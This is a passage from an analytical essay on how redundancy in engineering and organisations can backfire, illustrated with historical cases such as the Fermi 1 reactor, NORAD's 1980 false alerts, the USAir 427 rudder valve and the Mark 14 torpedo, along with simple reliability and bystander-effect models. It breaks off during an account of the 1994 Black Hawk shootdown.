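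It is hard to confirm through testing that even a good switch is reliable enough. Johnson and Butler calculate that the pair must recover from more than 99.95% of single faults to keep the risk below two in a million. Confirming this would take about 20,000 deliberately introduced faults, or 14 days of testing at one a minute. For a system with five processors and a permitted failure rate of one in a billion, the required recovery rate is 99.99982%, and the tests would take almost 1.9 years. Johnson and Butler therefore recommend making the logic simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it works.

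Faults are hard to diagnose partly because parts do not always fail the way designers expect. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upwards because of a faulty accelerometer, an instrument that measures changes in motion. It had a backup. But according to Downer, the designers had assumed that a broken accelerometer would send no voltage, and this one sent a high voltage, which confused the computer. People also misdiagnose faults when they do the switching. Before a British Midland airliner crashed in 1989, its pilots responded to trouble in one engine by shutting down the other.

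The American military had similar trouble in the 1980s with an experimental version of the F-16 fighter. Its flight-control computer had three channels, each running on its own clock. The developers feared a common-cause failure, in which lightning or electromagnetic interference could knock out all three channels at once if they ran in step. But with separate clocks, healthy channels could read the sensors at slightly different moments and reach different answers, which made it harder to tell whether a channel was faulty. Johnson and Butler report that most of the anomalies in the test flights came from oversights in combining separately developed systems. Many came directly from unexpected interactions between the separate clocks and the software that managed the redundancy. Still, a single channel would have left the pilot with no backup when it failed.

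Recovery software can also spread a fault across a network. On 15 January 1990, a timing error in AT&T's fault-recovery software affected all 114 of the company's long-distance switching systems and blocked about half of the calls on the network for nine hours. AT&T's chairman, Robert Allen, called it "a condition that spread throughout the network because of our redundancy". Without automatic recovery, the original fault would probably have inconvenienced far fewer callers. But the same software presumably dealt with many smaller faults, and a fair comparison would have to count those as well.

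### The plate at the bottom of the Fermi reactor

The clearest case of a safety device causing an accident comes from civilian nuclear power. Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, was cooled by liquid sodium. Safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission worried that melted fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and start an uncontrolled chain reaction, so late in the design the builders added plates of zirconium, a heat-resistant metal, to spread any melted fuel out.

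On 5 October 1966, one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The operators noticed strange readings and shut the reactor down, and nobody was hurt. Engineers took more than a year to find and identify the loose plate. They removed the remaining plates, and the reactor ran again from 1970 without them.

This accident almost certainly would not have happened without the plates. No melted fuel had threatened the reactor before the plates caused some to melt, and their removal allows a rare comparison of the same reactor with and without the backup. Still, the comparison does not fully settle whether adding them was a mistake. The plates were meant to prevent a catastrophe that might have killed many people, and they caused an expensive accident that killed nobody. If a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the blockage,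 the plates are worth having if they cause fewer than a thousand blockages for each catastrophe they prevent.

Nobody knew either of these rates in 1966. But better fastenings could have removed most of the danger while keeping the plates' protection. The builders had examined how the plates would behave in a meltdown more carefully than how they would behave in normal operation, when they sat unused in a fast stream of sodium.

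### The bomber that watched the radar

In 1961, SAC began keeping a B-52 in the air near the missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. The crew could check whether the radar was still standing if its communication lines went dead, as they did that November. The aircraft also belonged to SAC's airborne alert, a force of bombers that stayed in the air ready to attack, so it carried hydrogen bombs.

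On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of the B-52 on this mission. A crew member had stowed foam cushions near a heating vent. The crew tried to reach the air base at Thule but had to bail out, and one of the seven men died. The bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but the bombs' safety design prevented a nuclear explosion.

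In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan argues that the crash could have produced a convincing false warning of war. If the bomber had hit the radar, SAC would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircrew who were supposed to explain such a loss. If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the bomb alarm system at Thule might also have reported a detonation. Officers would then have had several signs of a Soviet attack that seemed separate but all came from the crash of one burning aircraft.

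This argument is about what might have happened, and some of its steps are weak. American designers had worked hard to prevent accidents from causing a nuclear explosion, and none of the four bombs in this crash produced one. The pilot had also reported the emergency and asked to land at Thule. If that message had reached SAC's headquarters, officers there would have had an innocent explanation. Other radars and the lack of further explosions would soon have provided evidence against an attack. But a crash near the radar was more likely than it would have been on an ordinary flight, because the mission kept the bomber nearby and Thule was the natural place to land in an emergency.

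There is a stronger case that the bombs did net harm than that the aircraft did. An unarmed plane with a radio could have checked on the radar just as well. It could still have crashed into the radar, but it could not have contaminated the ice with plutonium or caused a nuclear explosion. SAC had given one aircraft two jobs, checking on the radar and carrying bombs on alert. The second job created the greater danger and did nothing to prevent false alarms. After the crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on routine alert.

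### A test message that looked like an attack

Twelve years later, a check on the warning system's telephone lines caused false warnings of its own. At its headquarters in Colorado, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, collected data from warning satellites and radars. It passed its analysis to SAC, to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and to a reserve command centre in Maryland. NORAD continuously sent these centres filler messages to show that the lines were working, using the same circuits that would carry a real warning.

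*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, traces the error to a failed chip in the equipment that assembled the filler messages. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, which cost 46 cents according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Both the affected part of the message and the command post that received it varied at random.

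The first false display appeared on 28 May 1980 and lasted six seconds. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, records that SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the screen in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began an investigation.

At about 2.26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected no launches. In less than two minutes, SAC nevertheless ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared and the crews shut the engines down, but then the screen showed missiles again, this time 2,020. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began to show missiles, including 220 that had supposedly already landed.

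By this time every command post believed that the data were false, according to Hart and Goldwater. The Pentagon duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But this type of conference also set off precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. In Maryland, the aircraft that would serve as the national emergency command post taxied into position for take-off, according to the National Security Archive. The alert ended 33 minutes after the first false display.

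NORAD added an automatic block on false data and ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error came back, and the block failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

Numbers such as 200, 220 and 2,020 would result if 2s replaced some of the zeros in a message. The 9,000 missiles on 28 May and the six on 6 June do not fit this pattern, and the official accounts do not explain them. The investigators still had good reason to blame the chip, because they traced all three incidents to the same piece of equipment.

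NORAD's own screens received their data by a separate route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD could therefore tell the other centres that it saw no attack. But the separate route also hid the error from the people best placed to find it, because they could not see what NORAD was sending out.

Redundancy also helped to end the alarms. SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from satellites and from radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, and those displays showed no attack. The missile counts in the false warnings followed no sensible pattern and differed between the command centres. Officers with only one screen could not have compared these sources. But SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, so he acted before making the comparison.

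Hart and Goldwater insist that the country was nowhere near launching a nuclear war, because people recognised the errors and the bombers had taken only precautionary steps. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators have the better evidence on the risk of a launch, since many more decisions were required after bombers started their engines before an attack could happen. But a crisis could have begun without those decisions, for instance if Soviet observers had misread the activity at American bases. Brown worried instead that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

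In these incidents, NORAD checked its lines by sending blank attack warnings, and a faulty chip turned them into reports of attack by changing the zeros in them. If NORAD had sent nothing when it had nothing to report, the chip would have had no zeros to change, but nobody would have known whether the lines worked. GAO reports that NORAD kept checking the lines but replaced the blank warnings with standard test messages for communications lines, which had no space for a number of missiles. NORAD also installed a display that showed its staff what they were sending. SAC told duty officers that in most circumstances they should compare NORAD's data with the direct data before alerting the bombers.

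NORAD also had a good backup. After 6 June it switched to a reserve computer with completely different hardware and software, according to the Department of Defense memorandum.

### Five control centres and fifty missiles

The failure at Warren Air Force Base on 23 October 2010 followed from an arrangement the Air Force designed to survive a nuclear attack. A squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five underground launch control centres. Each centre is primarily responsible for ten missiles but can monitor and command all 50, so the remaining centres can take over if an enemy destroys one or more.

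The centres share a communications network, so they have to query the missiles in a fixed order. That morning, one centre began sending its queries out of turn. Its signals interfered with those of the other four, and missiles across the squadron began to report errors. The crews eventually took all five centres off the network and brought them back one at a time, leaving out the faulty one. The badly installed circuit card that the Union of Concerned Scientists describes had therefore affected 40 missiles for which the faulty centre was not primarily responsible.

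The Air Force said safety was never at risk. The missiles did not move towards a launch, guards and alarms still protected the sites, and an airborne command post could have taken over if the President had ordered an attack. These points reasonably address the fear of an accidental launch, but they are a less complete answer to Blair's concern about cancelling an unauthorised one. No unauthorised launch was in progress, so the incident reduced the margin of safety without causing an accident.

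If each centre had controlled only its own ten missiles, a fault like this one would have cut contact with ten missiles instead of 50. But every other serious fault in a centre would also have cut contact with ten, whereas in the linked system the other centres can take over. If faults strike one centre at a time, the linked system loses contact with more missiles on average only if more than one fault in five spreads to the whole squadron, since a fifth of 50 is ten. The real share was probably much lower, because centres had gone offline before without affecting the whole squadron.

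Averages don't show how large each failure is, though. The linked system has rare large failures instead of frequent small ones. Losing contact with ten missiles on five occasions is mostly a maintenance problem, while losing contact with 50 at once prompts a report to the President and may look like sabotage. The linked design makes sense for surviving an attack, but it is more doubtful in peacetime, when officers have to judge whether a sudden loss of contact has an innocent cause.

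### Too many places to steer from

All the backups on the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* were working. The crew could control the steering and engines from several stations on the bridge and elsewhere, so they could still control the ship if battle damaged one station. The bridge stations used touchscreens, and the crew could transfer control between them electronically.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was entering the busy Singapore Strait. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered another sailor to take over the speed at the next station. The crew accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering, although the steering worked from the station beside him.

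The transfer had centered the rudder, and the ship began to drift left. When the crew tried to slow down, the sailor at the second station at first reduced power to only one of the two propellers, because their controls were not linked. This turned the ship further left, into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. Control passed between stations several more times as the crew tried to understand what had happened. Sailors in a compartment near the stern regained steering about three minutes after the first report, too late to avoid the collision, which killed ten sailors.

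The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the collision mainly on the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. It also criticised the crew's use of a "backup manual" mode. This mode was a fallback for the computer-assisted system, and it let one station take over the steering without the consent of the station in control. The captain preferred it because it seemed to give more direct control.

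A destroyer with only one steering position would have avoided this accident, but it would be much easier to disable in battle and would have no backup in a real steering failure. The Navy kept the spare stations and decided to replace the touchscreen throttles with physical ones, whose position sailors can see and feel. The change addresses the danger that the extra stations had added, confusion about who controls what, but it gives up some of the flexibility that had made the touchscreens attractive.

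## Failures that backups hide

A part with no backup stops the machine when it breaks, so somebody repairs it. If the part has a backup, the machine may carry on as before, and nobody has a reason to look for the fault. The machine then has less protection than its operators think, and may stay that way for years.

A standby unit can fail while it sits idle. An emergency generator with a flat starter battery looks the same as a working one until the mains power goes out. Downer points out that vibration or moisture can damage idle parts, and that some are faulty from the day of installation. A running unit can also hide the failure of its partner. If two pumps share a load and one breaks, the other keeps the water flowing. Operators can check the generator by starting it, but they have to test each pump with the other switched off, because running both together will not show that one has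 failed.

Devices that prevent wrongful actions can hide faults in the same way. Suppose a weapon fires only when two switches are closed, and one of them sticks in the closed position. The weapon still doesn't fire, so it appears to be working normally, but a fault that closes the other switch would now set it off.

### The arithmetic of an untested spare

Suppose a standby unit fails at a constant rate of λ per year, and a crew tests it every τ years and repairs it at once if it is dead. Just after a test, the chance that it is dead is zero. Just before the next one, the chance has risen to about λτ. The average over the whole interval is about half of that:

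average unavailability ≈ λτ/2.

This approximation works only when λτ is small. Over long intervals it overestimates the average, because a unit that has failed cannot fail again. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ). The table uses λ = 0.1, or one failure in ten years, and assumes the main unit has a 10% chance of failing in any year.

| Time between tests | Average chance that the standby is dead | Yearly chance that the main unit fails and the standby is dead |
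|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| One year | 5% | 0.5% |
| Ten years | 37% | 3.7% |

The last row somewhat overstates the risk, because any failure of the main unit in those ten years would also test the standby. Even so, the test schedule alone can determine whether the pair is very safe or hardly safer than one unit, since the units share no weakness and their quality is the same in every row. An engineer who assumed monthly tests would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 90 if nobody tested the standby for ten years.

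The effect is just as large when both units run all the time and either one is enough. If each unit fails once in ten years on average, the first failure comes after about five years. If nobody notices it, the survivor runs for another ten years, so the pair lasts 15 years on average instead of ten for a single unit. But if somebody repairs the first failure within a day, the survivor has only about one chance in 3,650 of failing during the repair. The average time until both are down then rises to more than 18,000 years, so almost all the benefit of the second unit comes from repairing the first failure promptly.

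Testing too often can make the standby less available. If each test takes it out of service for a day, weekly tests make it unavailable 14% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the best interval is about 12 weeks, and the standby is then unavailable 2.3% of the time. Technicians can also disable the standby during a test by leaving a valve shut or a cable loose. If this happens in one test in a hundred and the standby stays disabled until the next test, no schedule can bring its unavailability below about 1%.

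### Rasmussen and Reason on defence in depth

Designers of hazardous plants use several lines of protection so that no single fault can cause a disaster, a practice known as defence in depth. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen calls defence in depth a fallacy unless managers take special precautions. He argues that people can be extremely reliable when their mistakes have immediate and visible effects, as drivers are in the Paris rush hour. In a plant with defence in depth, a mechanic who disables one safeguard sees nothing happen. The longer the mistake stays in the system, the more likely it is to coincide with others.

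Rasmussen concludes that shortening the life of hidden errors would improve safety more than making them rarer. In the formula λτ/2, halving the failure rate λ has the same effect as halving the test interval τ. But a manager can cut τ by a factor of 12 by testing monthly instead of yearly, whereas making a component 12 times more reliable may be impossible.

He also thinks that cost-cutting makes the problem worse. Managers see at once what they save by dropping an inspection, but not how much safety they lose. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argues that defences therefore tend to weaken when pressure to save money dominates. His example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made choices that seemed sensible for their own part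 of the work, and none of them could see how little safety margin was left. The argument is plausible, but accident investigations are biased evidence for it, because they rarely cover organisations that cut costs just as hard without an accident.

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason makes a similar argument about people. An active failure, such as a pilot's mistake, has an immediate effect. A latent failure is an earlier decision or action whose damage appears only when something else goes wrong. Reason uses "latent failure" more broadly than engineers do, to cover a poor training policy as well as a broken part. He compares latent failures to germs that live in the body and cause disease only under stress. He also writes that elaborate defences make a system "opaque to those who control it".

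Reason's figures come from an American nuclear industry analysis of 180 significant events in 1983 and 1984. The analysts identified 387 root causes, and by his estimate operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the others originated in maintenance or in decisions by managers and designers. The figures support his advice to look beyond the control room, but they don't show how long the faults had gone unnoticed or whether backups had hidden them. Reason calls the comparison with germs "far from being a workable theory" and adds that it would be of little use if investigators could recognise latent failures only after an accident.

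Reason also gives an argument for redundancy. Fewer hidden faults can cause an accident in a simpler system, because it has fewer defences. A plant with five safeguards, two of them broken without anyone knowing, is still better protected than a plant with one. Searching for weaknesses can also be dangerous. The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant happened during an electrical test whose plan required the operators to switch off the emergency cooling system. They later disabled the reactor's remaining defences while struggling to keep it running.

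### A rudder valve with two slides

The Boeing 737 had a backup that could fail without the pilots knowing. The hydraulic unit that moved the rudder had a fluid-control valve with two slides, one inside the other, so that a single jam would not force the rudder to one side. After two unexplained crashes, near Colorado Springs and Pittsburgh, nine specialists spent over five months examining the aircraft's flight controls for the FAA's *B737 Flight Control System Critical Design Review Report* (1995).

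If one slide jammed, the other could counteract it. In the best case, the pilots kept full use of the rudder, but at half its maximum speed. They might not notice the jam, and the aircraft could go on flying with it. A second jam could then move the rudder without a command from the pilots. The only routine check on the slides was for gross fluid leakage, and the team recommended developing one that would detect a single jam. It also found that nobody seemed to have applied a standard when deciding how often to inspect parts that could fail unnoticed, and that some were not inspected at all. The team nevertheless found nothing that required immediate action, and it considered the two-slide design vital to safety.

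USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, the outer, secondary slide had most likely jammed and the primary slide had then travelled too far, moving the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. In findings reproduced by the FAA (2022), the NTSB rejected the alternative explanation that the crew held the rudder hard over until the aircraft hit the ground.

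The backup slide therefore probably contributed to the accident, but it may have jammed only moments before the crash. In that case, the accident resembles the one at the Fermi reactor more than a failure that lay hidden for months. The physical evidence could not settle when the slide jammed. In a submission summarised in AVweb's *USAir 427*, the pilots' union argued that some jams of the backup slide leave no marks.

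The crash also does not show that the second slide did more harm than good. With one slide, a single jam could have pushed the rudder over, and nobody knows how many such jams the second slide had already overcome. FlightGlobal put the rate of fatal crashes from this cause at one in 37.5 million flights. It also noted that the rudder's spare hydraulic supplies made no difference once the valve had jammed.

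Regulators have since given this risk more attention. In the Federal Register (2024), the FAA called it a "catastrophic single latent failure plus one", meaning that a hidden fault has left the aircraft one further failure from disaster. The agency's new rules for airliners took effect that September and, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024), standardise requirements it had previously imposed case by case.

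### The torpedo with several faults

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, whose exploder had two triggers. The magnetic trigger responded to a ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field, so the torpedo could explode under the keel, where a ship has no armour. The contact trigger fired when the torpedo hit something. Either trigger could set off the torpedo, so each could make up for the other's failure.

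Captains soon complained that well-aimed torpedoes did nothing. In the summer of 1942, crews fired some into nets and found that they ran about ten feet too deep. According to ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter from the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, peacetime tests had missed this because the depth control and the depth recorder both relied on water pressure, and both sat where the pressure gave a false reading. The recorder's error therefore hid the depth control's error. Earlier net tests had disagreed with the recorder, but the testers discounted the net results.

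The magnetic trigger had helped to hide the depth error. Some torpedoes aimed at the side of a ship passed underneath, but the trigger set them off and they damaged the ship anyway. Once crews corrected the depth, some torpedoes began exploding as much as 50 feet too early, because they now entered the ship's magnetic field at a shallower depth, some distance from the hull. Submariners thought this happened to about 10% of their shots, while the bureau estimated no more than 2%. Through a periscope, an early explosion could look like a hit.

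On 24 June 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to disconnect the magnetic trigger, according to the Navy history paper *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017), though the official history gives the date as 24 July. The torpedoes stopped exploding early, but now they hit ships without exploding. The submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 at a large Japanese oil tanker and claimed 12 hits, yet the tanker stayed afloat. Tests at Pearl Harbor, including shots into a cliff, showed that a hard, square impact could stop the firing pin from striking properly, so the contact trigger was more likely to fail on a well-aimed shot. Cox reports that captains had more success when they hit ships at an angle.

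The contact trigger's fault went uncorrected for a year and a half of war. A mid-1943 report listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. The backup trigger was only part of the reason the fault stayed hidden. Torpedoes that passed under a ship or exploded early never tested the contact trigger, so faults earlier in the sequence hid the later one. The Navy had also done almost no realistic testing before the war, because torpedoes were expensive and the magnetic trigger was secret. A few live shots at a target ship would probably have revealed more than any change to the design.

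The Mark 14 is mainly an example of a weapon failing to work rather than accidentally harming its users. Duds and early explosions endangered submarines by alerting the enemy. A torpedo could also circle back and sink the submarine that fired it, as happened to the USS *Tang* in 1944. But the *Tang*'s torpedo was a newer type, and the two triggers did not cause it to circle.

### Alarms, neglect and net harm

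Engineers can reduce the number of hidden failures by giving each unit an alarm that reports faults even while the system keeps working, but the alarm must miss very few of them. In the example of two running units, repairing every first failure within a day gave an average of more than 18,000 years before both were down. If the alarm misses one failure in ten, and nothing else reveals those failures, the average falls to about 60 years. An undetected failure then occurs about once in 50 years, and the surviving unit lasts about ten more. That is still six times the average life of a single unit, but the alarm now needs to be tested too.

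Alarms also give false alerts. A ship with 200 monitored units, each producing one false alert a year, would get about four a week, and its crew might start to ignore them. Real but minor faults can also obscure serious ones. The FAA review found that small, non-hazardous faults in the 737's yaw damper, which makes automatic rudder corrections, tended to mask or confuse the signs of more dangerous problems. Information about a fault also has to reach the people who depend on the equipment. On the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, the watch team did not know about faults in the ship's identification system.

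In the formula *pq* + *r*, a hidden fault in a backup raises *q*, the chance that the backup fails to stop an accident, but not *p* or *r*. Concealment alone, like a shared weakness, therefore only reduces the backup's benefit. For the backup to do net harm, there must be another problem, such as the backup causing accidents itself, as the 737's second slide may have done, or people neglecting the main unit because they trust the backup.

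According to the earlier table, if the standby is tested yearly, neglect would have to make the main unit fail 20 times as often as before to cancel the standby's benefit. If nobody tests the standby for ten years, it is dead 37% of the time on average, and the main unit would have to fail only 2.7 times as often. The two unmonitored pumps have an even smaller margin. They stop every 15 years on average instead of every ten, so the second pump does net harm if each stoppage becomes more than one and a half times as damaging. That could happen if the operators no longer keep an emergency supply because the water has kept flowing for so long.

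## People who rely on the next check

In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan distinguishes the spare parts of a machine, which are usually unaware of each other, from the people and offices in an organisation, which are "backup systems that are aware of one another". This awareness can lead to social shirking, in which people leave the job to others. For example, a guard may watch less closely when there is a second guard. The same awareness can also lead to overcompensation, in which people take more risk because there is a backup. People may also shirk when they monitor a dependable automatic system.

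The person who makes the first check may relax or take more risks, relying on the next one. Either can raise *p* in the accident formula *pq* + *r*. If *p* rises far enough, the system becomes less safe even though all the equipment works.

### How many guards are enough?

Sagan's 2004 article includes a model of social shirking among guards at a nuclear facility. According to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), a reply in the same issue, the model assumes that a guard working alone is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are therefore each 60% effective, three are each 45% effective, and six are useless.

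Suppose that one effective guard is enough to stop an attack and the guards succeed or fail independently. If each is effective with probability *e*, then *N* guards all fail with probability (1 − *e*)ᴺ, and the force succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ. For two guards with *e* = 0.6, this is 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

Bunn changes one assumption so that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of what remains, instead of by a fixed 15 points. He also tries a 5% reduction.

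| Guards | Total, if each addition takes off 15 points | Total, if each addition takes off 15% | Total, if each addition takes off 5% | Total, with no shirking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% | 99.98% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the second guard helps, the third slightly reduces security, and the fifth leaves the facility less secure than with one. With the 15% loss, security peaks at five guards and then declines slowly, falling below the single-guard level only at 14. With the 5% loss, the force is almost certain to succeed at any size a facility is likely to consider. All three versions assume shirking, but they have quite different implications for whether a manager with four guards should hire a fifth.

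Bunn considers the proportional loss more plausible, because many facilities employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't believe that adding a few more makes everyone useless. This is weak evidence, since Sagan was questioning the managers' faith in numbers. But Bunn's main objection is that nobody has published data on how effectiveness changes with the size of a guard force. This relationship may also differ between countries and types of facility. Bunn notes that Sagan did not conclude that nuclear plants should stop adding guards.

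Adding guards might even make each one more effective at first. Some guards at American nuclear plants told an advocacy group that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. To illustrate, Bunn starts with a lone guard who is 10% effective and raises every guard's effectiveness by a fifth with each guard added, up to ten. With nine guards, each is only 43% effective, but the force is almost certain to succeed.

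More guards can also make a traitor among them less dangerous. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but the same loss would barely weaken a force of 20. A larger force also has enough people to require two to work together on every critical task. But Bunn adds some causes of declining security that Sagan had not mentioned. A plant that expands its force in a hurry may make its guards work longer hours, or hire people with less training and weaker background checks. Interviews suggested that this was happening at some American plants after 2001.

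Suppose one person working alone misses a problem with probability *m*, and shirking raises that to *m*′ for each person when there are two. If their misses are independent, both miss the problem with probability *m*′², so adding the second person does net harm only if *m*′ is greater than √*m*. Sagan's lone guard misses 25% of attacks, so each of two guards could miss up to 50% before the pair did worse. The margin is larger for a technician who overlooks one mistake in 10,000 when working alone. Each of two technicians could overlook one in 100, a hundred times as many, and together they would still catch as many mistakes as one working alone.

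A second check is reassuring only if the two people overlook different mistakes. If both skip the same awkward inspection because each assumes the other has done it, the second person adds nothing, and the first is less careful than they would be alone.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, rejects the comparison with spare parts and considers redundancy largely irrelevant to the security of nuclear facilities. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Apostolakis doubts that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. If stopping an attack takes two effective guards, a lone guard always fails. Three guards who are each 75% effective then succeed 84% of the time, compared with 56% for two, so redundancy begins only with the third guard. Apostolakis recommends starting from the risk of a terrorist attack instead. Bunn similarly argues that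 a force that easily defeats three attackers may lose to ten, so a success percentage means little until somebody specifies the threat. These objections make Sagan's model less useful for decisions about guards, but they matter less for weapon checks, where one person who notices a live warhead can stop the work.

Mock attacks could in principle provide better evidence. American nuclear facilities hold exercises in which both sides carry harmless weapons similar to those used in laser tag, and Bunn proposes using the results to measure the effect of force size. But the guards know when a test is taking place, so that is when they are least likely to shirk.

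### When many people see the same problem

Psychologists call social shirking the bystander effect. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talked over an intercom from separate rooms and heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% among those who believed one other person could hear it, and to 31% among those who believed four others could.

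The other voices were recordings, so there was no real group of witnesses. If real witnesses had acted independently at these rates, the chance that at least one would go for help in time would have been 85% with one witness, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra witnesses would have been almost useless, but they would not have left the victim noticeably worse off. Even a drop in individual effort from 85% to 31% may therefore only reduce the benefit of adding people.

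Inspections are harder to interpret. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth that year, apparently because its switches were installed upside-down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the mistake. But if the reviewers all worked from the same drawings, they could have missed the same error without anyone shirking. We can't tell from the crash alone whether shirking or a shared source of error was responsible.

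The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in 1985 how extra people could do net harm even if all of them are rational and see the problem. In his *volunteer's dilemma*, each of *N* people receives a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, but anyone who acts suffers a smaller loss *c*. The loss might be the embarrassment of interrupting a senior officer with what turns out to be a false alarm. They all decide at the same time and cannot consult one another.

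A person on their own will always act, since *b* − *c* is better than nothing. In a group, suppose that each person waits with probability *q* (a different *q* from the one in the accident formula). Acting is worth *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting is worth *b* unless all the other *N* − 1 people wait too, so on average it is worth *b*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹). If acting were worth more, everyone would act, and if waiting were worth more, nobody would. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, the two must therefore be equal, which gives *q*ᴺ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is *q*ᴺ, or

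P(nobody acts) = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

The table shows the result when the cost of acting is a tenth of the benefit.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

Every additional person increases the risk, which approaches 10% in a very large group. In the economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, adding people doesn't always increase the risk. Every new team member reduces the effort of the others, so a more redundant system can be less reliable. But if relaxing slightly already saves each person a lot of trouble, they relax only slightly, and the system can stay as reliable as before.

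Laboratory evidence supports only part of Diekmann's prediction. The economists Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith reported in 2017 that people in larger groups volunteered less often, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. People do not weigh the drawbacks and benefits of volunteering as exactly as the equation requires, and in a large group somebody usually acts.

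Diekmann's game also has other equilibria, in which one person always acts and the rest leave it to them. A commander can bring one about by naming the person responsible, which removes the risk in the model. Making it easier to act also reduces the risk. If the burden of acting is a thousandth of the benefit instead of a tenth, the chance that nobody in a group of ten acts falls from 7.7% to about 0.05%.

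Aircraft carriers use something like this second remedy. Dulac and colleagues describe how at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the equipment that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Junior sailors cannot order a landing, however. In peacetime an unnecessary abort does little harm, because the pilot can usually circle and try again. Dulac and colleagues warn against expecting the same success in systems where delay is expensive or where one person's decision can disrupt someone else's work.

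### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that the United States and its allies had set up to protect Iraq's Kurds. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation, describes a series of checks that should have prevented the attack.

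The fighters were meant to be first into the zone each day, to make sure it was clear before other aircraft entered, but the Black Hawks were already there. The daily flight order listed the helicopters without times because their schedules were uncertain, and the F-15 pilots did not know about them. The helicopter crews used a different radio frequency, so they could not hear the F-15 pilots discussing them.

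An AWACS aircraft, a flying radar station and control centre, was responsible for warning the fighters about other traffic. Its crew knew that the helicopters had entered the zone, and they had electronic information about friendly aircraft near the fighters' radar contacts. The F-15 pilots twice reported finding unknown aircraft, but nobody on the AWACS told them about the Black Hawks.

The pilots also tried identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that queries an aircraft by radio and recognises friendly ones by a coded reply, but got no reliable friendly response. The president of the Air Force's investigation board said this was because the helicopters were using the wrong code in one of the system's modes. GAO rejected this explanation because the pilots should have received a reply despite the wrong code, given how they said they had queried the helicopters. In a later analysis,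 the Air Force could not establish why they did not.

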